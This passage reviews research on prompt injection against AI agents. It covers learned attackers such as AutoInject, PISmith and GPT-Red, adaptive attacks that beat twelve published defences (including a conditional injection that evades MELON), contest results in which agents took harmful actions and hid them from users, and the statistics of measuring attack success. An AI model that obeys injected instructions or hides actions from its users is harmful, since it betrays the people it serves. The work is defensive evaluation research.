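AutoInject, introduced in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), adds a short learned string to a stock attack and gets extra information from failed attempts. A second language model compares each new string with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. That estimate becomes part of the reward, so one failure can score higher than another. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of cases. The rate was 25.0% without the comparisons, 19.4% without updates to the attacker's weights, and 17.4% without either. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the attacker succeeded in 90.5% of cases without comparisons or weight updates, so training mattered much less.

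Several of AutoInject's strings repeated a word from Latin liturgy, and one of these strings worked in 70 of 949 cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect that the word came from examples in the attacker's prompt.

**PISmith** addresses two problems that arise when the attacker rarely succeeds during training. The attacker tends to copy its few successes until all its attacks look alike, and the many failures outweigh those successes in the training signal. PISmith rewards varied output when the success rate is low and gives rare successes up to several times their usual weight. Against a model specially trained to resist injections, its attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average across 13 benchmarks of question answering and similar tasks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the reward for variety and to 57% without the extra weight.

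Extra weight on successes can't help if there are none. When Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained PISmith and RL-Hammer directly against two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra, neither attacker ever succeeded. They then kept PISmith's method but trained the attacker against increasingly robust targets, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. The finished attacker broke Luna within ten attempts in 93.8% of AgentDyn cases and Terra in 45.0%.

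The order of targets strongly affected the results. The attacker's success rate against Luna within ten attempts was 87.5% when training began with GPT-5-nano, but 1.4% when it began with the older GPT-4o-mini. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, the attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After a further stage against Luna, 1.9% of its attempts on Terra succeeded, which was enough for the last stage to build on. Testing the attacker on the next target takes little compute, so a tester can check for some successes before starting each new stage.

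One example suggests that the attacker learned to add its goal to the user's task instead of replacing the task. The version trained on GPT-4o-mini ordered the agent, in capital letters, to cancel the user's task. The final version rewrote the task as a list of steps, with the attacker's goal as the first. This attack requires the user's exact request, which a stranger sending an email would not know. The overall figure for Terra includes cases the attacker trained on. The attacker's success rate was 58.3% in the coding domain, where it trained, and 45.0% and 31.7% in the other two.

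### Cost and results

| | Attacker model | Reported cost of training | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.5 | About as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model | 84% of contest scenarios against GPT-5.1 |
| RL-Hammer | 8 billion parameters | One server of H200 chips, 40 passes over 310 training cases | InjecAgent: 98% against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 |
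| AutoInject | 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 260 queries per case, or about 1.5 hours on one Titan RTX graphics card | AgentDojo: 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.5% against GPT-5-nano |
| PISmith | 4 billion parameters | 100 training samples in its basic form, more for agents | InjecAgent: 95% against GPT-5-nano |
| Climbing the Hill | 4 billion parameters | Three rounds of PISmith training, each against a commercial model | AgentDyn, within ten attempts: 93.8% against Luna, 45.0% against Terra |

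The last column can't serve as a ranking because the benchmarks, targets and numbers of attempts differ too much. AutoInject trains afresh on each case, so although it appears to need the least compute, covering all 949 AgentDojo cases could take about 1,400 hours on one GPU. The total may be lower because it stops early when an attack succeeds. RL-Hammer writes eight attacks per training case on each pass, about 99,000 in total, but once trained, it can write new ones with little compute.

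Some trained attackers also work on new targets. Without further training, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases. Its success rate against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was initially 35.5%, and one more round of training raised it to 82.3%. The retrained attacker then reached 73.9% against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. RL-Hammer's attacks transferred less reliably. The attacker it trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 1% of the time against GPT-5.

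### Who can afford and inspect a trained attacker

OpenAI describes GPT-Red as the largest documented safety training run. The company keeps the model internal so that hostile users can't get it. It also hasn't released the code or, as Yin and colleagues point out, the details of the training recipe. If only a few laboratories can build such attackers, everyone else has to trust those laboratories' claims about how well their models resist them.

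Much of the objection about cost does not apply to the smaller projects. All four have released their code, and other researchers are using it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, retrained RL-Hammer on five A100 chips to test its own defence. A company with a modest budget can therefore train an attacker against its own agent. Criminals can train one too, which limits how much protection OpenAI gains by withholding GPT-Red.

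For outsiders, the main expense is often querying the target model, so the models that matter most can be the hardest to test. Wen and colleagues call their method costly because it needs so many queries, and warn that providers may ban accounts that send this many attacks. Yin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol, the most robust and most expensive model in the GPT-5.6 family. They could only run the attacker they had already trained against Terra, and it succeeded in 2.9% of attempts on Sol.

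The objection about inspection is harder to answer because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to measure its robustness. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red fails to find may be absent from both. Outside attackers provide a partial check. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, whereas the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts on Terra and 69.6% on Luna.

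These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different benchmarks and OpenAI's announced results are for Sol, on which the outside attacker also did poorly. But a customer who saw the low figure for "GPT-5.6" and then built an agent on Luna could badly underestimate the risk. OpenAI could fix much of this problem without releasing GPT-Red by publishing results for every model it sells and letting independent testers run GPT-Red under supervision.

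## Fixed attack sets compared with attacks that adapt

The argument for a unified framework starts from the premise that attackers adapt, for example by writing a different email when the first one fails. If so, a test that sends every agent the same stored emails will make agents look safer than they are. Since 2025, several teams have checked this by testing the same agents and defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks.

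### What counts as adapting

Suppose three testers each have ten attempts against an inbox assistant protected by a filter. The first sends ten emails from a published collection. The second sends one email ten times, because a model's behaviour varies randomly, so one attempt may get through. The third sends an email, sees that the filter caught it, and rewrites it to look like an ordinary calendar note.

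Only the third tester adapts. An attack is adaptive if the person or program that created it tailored it to the particular target, including the target's defences. A longer list covers more tricks, and repeating an attack gives it more chances to succeed, but neither uses information about the target.

An adaptive attack uses information about the system being tested, which can come from failed attempts or from a description of the defence. An attack that took thousands of queries to develop against an unprotected model is therefore a fixed attack when a tester replays it on the same model behind a new filter.

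Most published comparisons give the fixed attack one attempt and the adaptive attacker many, so they don't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of making more attempts. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, come closest to separating the two. They attacked computer-use agents, which operate a computer through the screen, mouse, keyboard and terminal. In each of 50 cases, the user's task led the agent to a forum where the attacker had planted a comment. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did the damage, such as deleting a file, and also finished the user's task.

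SIR's attacker writes each comment using a list of principles, such as presenting the harmful step as a prerequisite for the user's task. In the full version, a language model reads the trajectory of each failed attack, identifies what blocked it and adds a new principle to the list.

| Agent | Stock template | Up to ten composed attacks, no feedback | Up to ten composed attacks, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
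| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The attacker gets the same number of attempts in the last two columns, so the difference between them comes from the feedback. The numbers are small. On Opus 4.8, feedback raised the count from 5 cases to 12. The attacker also kept its list from one case to the next, so by the later cases it had learned from far more than ten failures. When Xiong and colleagues froze the list of learned principles and tried it on 50 new cases without further feedback, it still raised the success rate from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini.

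This attacker could see the agent's screen and whatever reasoning it returned, which someone posting on a forum could not. But an outsider could practice on one agent and use what they learned to attack another. A single principle learned from failures on Opus 4.6 raised the attack success rate on Gemini from 8% to 18%.

Adapting an attack does not always help much. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's hundreds of revised attempts per scenario did barely better than one stock injection. Adaptation does help against many agents, including some strong ones, but testers have to measure how much it helps for each target.

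### Twelve defences that had looked strong

The best-known test of the premise is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

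"The Attacker Moves Second" describes one loop behind all its attacks, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the search. The researchers ran this loop in four ways, using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search led by a language model, and people. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. In the search led by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of an injection and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The reinforcement learning attacker also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

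| Defence | How it works | Stock attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text | 28% | 99% (search) |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% (search) |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks | – | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradients) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | – | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
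| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | – | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model to resist injections | 5% | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI Detector | Screens text with a small classifier | 15% | 90% (search) |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 26% | 94% (search) |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 0% | 71% (search) |
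| Model Armor | Screens text with Google's own detector | 28% | 90% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | – | Over 80% (reinforcement learning) |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags any tool call that recurs | 0% | 89% (search) |

The rates paired with a stock-attack result come from 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The defenses in those tests all ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Comparing the rates with the stock-attack results is fairer than the headline comparison with the developers' own figures, which came from other models and tests. Spotlighting, for example, already failed 28% of the time against the stock attack.

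Knowledge of the defence raised the success rate of the attack on MELON from 76% to 95% of scenarios on Llama 3.3. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise a file, and flags tool calls that recur. With that knowledge, the search soon found a conditional injection that told the agent to behave normally if it was only summarising a file, so the harmful tool call did not recur and MELON had nothing to flag.

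AgentDojo's stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so this fixed test could not have distinguished a useful defence from a useless one. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios and against the defended versions in 47% to 81%.

Nasr and colleagues did not give the stock attack 800 attempts, so their figures reflect the effect of more attempts as well as adaptation. But the search rarely needed that many. In scenarios where it succeeded, the median was 13 queries against undefended Gemini and between 14 and 46 with the defences in place. That is a small obstacle for an attacker who has a copy of the agent to practise on.

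The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29, and one of them beat the search by succeeding in 75%.

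The contest also suggests that the 12 defences are not equally weak. People got past both MELON and spotlighting, but MELON made this much harder. In the one scenario used for MELON, the share of submissions that worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode fell from 11.1% without the defence to 0.4% with it. In the spotlighting scenario, the share that worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% without spotlighting to 43.7% with it.

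### Eight agent defences and Google's tests of Gemini

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had adapted attacks to eight defences and succeeded more than 50% of the time against each (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025). Against a detector, they optimised a string to both hijack the agent and make the detector classify the text as harmless. One detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but it flagged only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. To pass a filter for gibberish, the string had to read like normal language, and to beat a defence that paraphrased the text, it had to still work after paraphrasing.

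This result shows that the defences can fail, but not how often they would. The attacker had the weights of both agents and full knowledge of the defences. The agents ran on small open models (Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), the test used 100 InjecAgent cases, and only six of the defences applied to the Llama agent. The benchmark's ordinary attack was also a weak baseline, succeeding against undefended agents 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Part of the rise therefore comes from using a much stronger attack, which would presumably have done well against an undefended agent too.

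Google DeepMind's results are less uniform. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with three automated attacks. They first developed injections against the undefended model and replayed them against each defence, then ran the attacks again with the defence in place from the start. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the replayed one.

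In the other eight, adapting made the attack less effective. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can make the feedback so noisy that the search misses injections that would beat it. A low adaptive score may then reflect only poor feedback to the attacker. All 24 results also come from a single scenario, in which a shared calendar event tries to extract the user's passport number.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, and a stored set of 1,799 prompts that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 then worked 18% of the time. But the strongest new attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 itself succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. These scenarios differ from those in the stored set, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much the stored set understated the risk. Still, a team that tested with only the stored set would have thought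 the problem was nearly solved.

### A cheaper adaptive attacker

An adaptive attack doesn't need weights, probabilities or a trajectory. The attacker in *AutoDojo* doesn't know which defence it faces and sees only how many times each injection worked. Over six rounds, a language model looks at the best attempts so far, guesses what kind of defence is stopping the rest and writes a new injection. The same injection has to work for every user request that leads the agent to read the poisoned text, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had asked.

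Even this modest attacker got past filters more often than the stock attack did. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the stock attack never got past PIGuard, while the adaptive one succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the rate against PIGuard rose only from 0% to 4.6%. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they used far more queries and could see the filter's confidence score. An adaptive success rate therefore depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries, so testers have to report the attacker's budget along with the rate.

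Success also depended on how specific the user's request was. If the user asks to change an address and gives the new one, an injected instruction stands out. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the attacker can add an item to the list, and a filter that checks for instructions will treat it as ordinary data. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request was specific and 54.2% of cases where it was open-ended.

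Three defences that restrict the agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, did much better. Damianakis and Psounis had tested the same three only with replayed injections, which left open whether adaptive attacks would succeed more often. In *AutoDojo*, they did so slightly against DRIFT (6.4% rather than 2.6% on GPT-4o-mini), but the success rate stayed at or below 11% for all three defences on every kind of task. Xinhang Ma led the work on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an outside team's adaptive test of ROPE would be stronger evidence.

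### A contest that became a fixed set

The adaptive attacks from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest on indirect prompt injection became a stored set, and OpenAI later used the contest's scenarios to test GPT-Red. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. An earlier Gray Swan challenge, held in spring 2025 and described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also included direct attacks.

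Contestants could read each response and revise their attacks. They broke every model, with success rates per attempt of 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Despite these low rates, they broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes continued at a roughly steady rate, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

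These conditions favored the attackers. Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to cause, and Gray Swan had asked developers to switch off their filters. The figures measure what determined people can do in one turn to models without those filters.

Dziemian and colleagues then took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replayed them on the 13 models and two others. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. A stored set of attacks collected from weak models is therefore of little use for testing a strong one.

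Of the stored attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call this a substantial improvement in robustness. It may be, but no contestant had attacked Gemini 3 Pro, while some of the stored attacks were in the set because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google saw the same kind of drop when it replayed stored attacks on Gemini 2.0 against that model's successor, but most of the apparent safety disappeared once someone attacked the new model directly.

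Most of the 2,679 attacks are not public. The UK and US government AI institutes have the full data, and each developer has the attacks on its own models. The public release contains only the 95 Qwen attacks that failed on every closed model, so it can't show how often attacks transfer. Gray Swan keeps the contest current by repeating it, and had held it five more times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

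### Which objections hold

A defender might reply that most real attackers don't adapt, but copy an injection from a website and send it to thousands of people. None of these experiments measured what attackers send in practice, so this could be true of most hostile email. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. If so, a current collection of known injections would be a reasonable test of how the assistant handles the attacks it typically receives.

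But someone has to write the text that others copy. In the Gray Swan contest, one person wrote a template that, with small changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Once such a template circulates, people with no skill can use it. Making a new one is also inexpensive. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. The objection justifies testing against known attacks, provided that someone keeps the list up to date, but it doesn't justify testing against only those attacks.

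Fixed sets are also inexpensive to run and repeatable, which is a mostly valid argument for using them. Two adaptive attackers may differ in skill, budget and luck, which makes their results hard to compare. *AutoDojo* raises a related problem with the attacks of Nasr and colleagues, which often needed a person in the loop and so are hard to repeat or scale. But even stored attacks are less repeatable than they seem. Many of the contest's successful attacks failed when replayed on the same model, so a tester should run each one several times. Repeatability also has little value once a fixed set always produces a success rate of zero.

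The strongest objection to concluding that adaptive attacks break every defence is that the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested are not a fair sample. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. An injected instruction cannot add a step to such a plan, however it is worded.

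This doesn't make fixed sets adequate, because a stored injection tests such a system no better than a reworded one does. The protection also holds only if the system's rules are correct, so the useful attacks target those rules, or tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed more than any other defence did.

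Fixed attack sets are still useful. If a stock injection works, it reveals a vulnerability without any adaptation, so it makes sense to run these tests first because they take less effort. Developers can also rerun stored attacks after an update to check whether earlier fixes still work. Adaptive attackers can use fixed sets as a starting point. *IterInject* (2026) builds its first attacks on 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues extracted from the contest.

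Fixed attack sets can also expose a weak adaptive attacker. The eight Gemini results where adapting made attacks less successful are visible only because Google had replayed old injections against the same defences. If stored attacks do better than an attacker that is supposed to adapt, the problem is with the attacker, and its low success rate is not evidence that the agent is safe.

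## Measuring how often and in how many ways an agent fails

In Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, only 0.5% of the attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). A developer could therefore make the same model look nearly safe or badly exposed by choosing whether to publish the success rate per attempt or per scenario.

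### From one attempt to a hundred

The success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. The attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose every email to the inbox assistant has the same probability *p* of extracting the tax documents, and no attempt affects the next. All *k* emails then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

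1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker has a 10% chance of at least one success after ten emails, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

The figure that matters depends on the attacker. If an attacker sends one email to each of 10,000 inboxes, the rate per attempt matters, since 0.5% would mean about 50 successes. ASR@k matters when the attacker wants one particular person's tax documents and can keep trying.

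The formula holds for a single scenario but can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many. Suppose two assistants each fail 1% of attempts across 100 scenarios, and an attacker makes 100 attempts at each scenario. If the first assistant fails 1% of the time in every scenario, the attacker will break about 63 of them. If the second always fails in one scenario and never in the other 99, the attacker will break only one. When Damianakis and Psounis ran PIMiner, the attacker with a library of strategies, on AgentDojo, it broke 31.9% of the scenarios at the first attempt and 57.3% within 32 attempts. If all the scenarios had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have broken practically all of them within 32 attempts.

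An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent. The tenth email may be better than the first because the attacker has learned from nine failures, or no better because the attacker is repeating the same trick. A tester who wants to know ASR@100 therefore has to make 100 attempts.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). The paper illustrates the first condition with a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better.

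Jailbreak researchers have made much the same mistake. One study reported that its method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used the most promising one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures are very weak evidence about which method is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries per request, using the intermediate strings it produces as it runs.

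Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of that study. As they made the model's output more random, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% for most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose. Many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one, which made at least one success likely over 49 tries. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most had scored below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a developer of a new attack should at least show that it beats sending the plain request repeatedly.

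The second condition can fail before anyone runs an attack. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests may show only that the model answers reasonable questions.

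### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as one. Call the share of real successes that it recognises its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of failures that it counts as successes its false positive rate (FPR). If the true success rate is *α*, the measured rate for single attempts will on average be

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The judge recognises 90% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, while on the second system those rates are 76% and 16%. Testers therefore need to know both of a judge's error rates for each target and attack method, not just its overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues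 also cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models.

False positives distort results most when real successes are rare and attempts are many. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one failed attack in a thousand as a success, and its errors are independent. If a tester makes 529 attempts in each scenario, an agent that never fails will appear to fail in 41% of scenarios. AgentDojo largely avoids this problem because ordinary code checks whether money or a file has moved. In Gray Swan's contest scenarios, code checks the tool call, but a language model usually has to judge whether the agent concealed the attack from its user. For a test like that, it makes sense to have a person read every trajectory that supposedly broke a robust agent, since there won't be many.

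### Impossible scenarios and unequal costs

Some attacks can't succeed because the agent isn't capable of carrying out the attacker's task. On AgentDojo, for example, attacks on GPT-4o could succeed in at most 63% of scenarios, so RL-Hammer's 51% success rate was about four-fifths of the possible maximum. This maximum differs between agents, so a less capable agent can look more secure than a more capable one.

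Damianakis and Psounis estimate the ceiling by giving the target the attacker's task as if it were the user's own request, 50 times per scenario. If the target never completes the task, they treat the scenario as impossible. They call this bound heuristic, and it could be too low because a model may refuse a plainly harmful request from its user but carry out the same action when an email presents it as routine.

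Attackers also differ in how much computing each attempt takes. Damianakis and Psounis counted the text that the models generated per attempt and converted it into seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). On AgentDojo, an attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds for their own program, AutoPI, 1.8 for the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, 2.9 for AutoDojo's and 14.4 for PIMiner. AutoPI can therefore make 24 attempts in the GPU time PIMiner needs for one. PIMiner's first attempt breaks 31.9% of scenarios, while AutoPI starts from a stock injection that breaks 10.4%. When both are limited to the same total computing power, the version of AutoPI that keeps rewriting the stock injection reaches 68.2% and PIMiner reaches 57.3%.

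Equal cost is the better basis for comparison when a company runs both the attacker and the target on its own hardware. It is less suitable when the target is a commercial model that charges per query. Damianakis and Psounis set no equal-cost budgets for Claude Haiku 5.5 because their figures leave out those fees. The number of attempts a budget allows also depends on who trains the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis include about 78 GPU-hours of training in the cost of the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, which limits it to 41 attempts per scenario. A company that downloads the trained attacker avoids that cost and could make 100 attempts per scenario within the same budget.

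The planned number of attempts can overstate how much a scenario was tested. In the contest scenarios, the model that writes AutoPI's injections refused to write them for some of the attacker's goals, so scenarios that were never broken received an average of 378 attempts instead of the planned 529.

### What six successes can show, and what none can

Against Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* each broke 5. If the 97 scenarios are a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 13% for AutoPI and about 2% to 12% for the other two. These intervals overlap almost completely, so we can't rank the attackers from these results. Testers would need roughly 8,000 independent scenarios for each attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

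Damianakis and Psounis nevertheless describe AutoPI's success rate on Haiku 5.5 as 20% to 50% higher than that of its rivals. The 20% is one extra scenario, and the 50% is two (6 against 4) on the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo's attacker could run. The stock injection that AutoPI starts with had already broken four scenarios. The result is fairly good evidence that Haiku 5.5 resists all of these attackers far better than the open model Qwen3.6-35B.

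On Qwen, the same attackers faced almost all of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, and the gap between 43% and 84% is too wide to be due to chance. Even there, the effective sample is smaller than it looks, because the scenarios reuse the same 97 user tasks, and an agent that always handles one task carefully will resist every attack paired with it.

If an attacker makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, testers can rule out only success rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a true rate of 1%, 300 failures in a row would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts with no successes.

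Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how far a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses about a model's failure rate. A clean result can be good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. For example, if a model passes all 520 prompts in a test, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

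These calculations assume roughly independent trials. Three hundred rewordings of one fake invoice, all sent to the same assistant, are closer to one trial than to 300. If the assistant has learned to reject invoices, all 300 attacks will fail.

The quality of the attacker matters as well as the number of trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would shift them by a factor of only 1.5. A weak attacker's failure is also poor evidence of safety, because it fails against safe and unsafe models alike. Testers can check for this by running their attacker on a model they know is vulnerable. AutoPI passes such a check, since it broke 43% of scenarios on Qwen with the same settings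 that broke 6% on Haiku 5.5.

### Why a high success rate can hide weaknesses

An attacker can succeed often by using one trick again and again. Damianakis and Psounis give a short argument for why testers should care. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best possible attacker who may use only technique *c*. Testers try some set *S* of techniques, out of the set *C* of all techniques. Then

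lowest *R*(*c*) in *S* ≥ lowest *R*(*c*) in *C*

When testers try only some of the possible attack techniques, the agent's lowest survival rate across the full set can't be higher than the lowest they found, and it may be much lower. Suppose an assistant survives fake authority in 90% of scenarios, forged tool results in 80% and instructions in another language in 40%. Testers who try only the first two will report a worst case of 80% instead of 40%, and more attempts with the same two techniques won't correct the error.

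Real attackers can do better still, because they can switch techniques between scenarios. If one technique succeeds in 30% of scenarios and another succeeds in a different 30%, an attacker who has both can succeed in 60%.

Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). By their account, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only turn injection, which imitates the format of a conversation so that planted text seems to come from someone else, the model survived in 36% of the same scenarios. The general attacker could also use turn injection, so it should have done at least as well, but it evidently spent its attempts on other techniques. This is one comparison on one model, but it shows that an adaptive search can leave a serious weakness largely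 unexplored.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence between how often attacks succeed and how varied they are. ASPIRE uses a list of an agent's tools to map the routes by which planted text might lead to a harmful action. It then runs tests and marks each route as open, blocked or untested. One language model, the Explore expert, looks for new weaknesses, while another, the Exploit expert, confirms and extends those that look promising. ASPIRE defines a weakness as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and an entry point, and counts it after one success.

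| Version of ASPIRE | Tests that succeeded | Distinct weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit expert alone | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore expert alone | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that judged the two experts by success rate alone would keep the one that found fewer than a third as many weaknesses as the other. The difference is partly due to the design, because the Exploit expert on its own could work only on ideas from the initial analysis.

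Defences can also rank differently on the two measures. PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, but removed only 12.5% of the distinct weaknesses. MELON lowered the success rate only to 51.0% but removed 18.8% of the weaknesses. All six of ASPIRE's injection methods still worked at least once against each defence.

ASPIRE's success rates are not comparable with most others in the field, because they are shares of the tests that ASPIRE chose to run, and ASPIRE writes the user's request as well as the attack. For example, it can have the user ask the agent to review a calendar and handle any follow-ups, an open-ended request that leaves room for an injection. He and colleagues compared ASPIRE with three attackers limited to the benchmarks' fixed requests. Those attackers succeeded less than 1% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, but some of the difference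 between their rates and ASPIRE's must come from ASPIRE's freedom to choose the request.

### PIAtlas, a catalogue of injection techniques

Testers need a common list of techniques to compare how many each attacker uses. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) propose such a list, PIAtlas, in *SoK*. It classifies an injection only by how its author constructed the text, not by the attacker's goal, where the text enters or which program found it.

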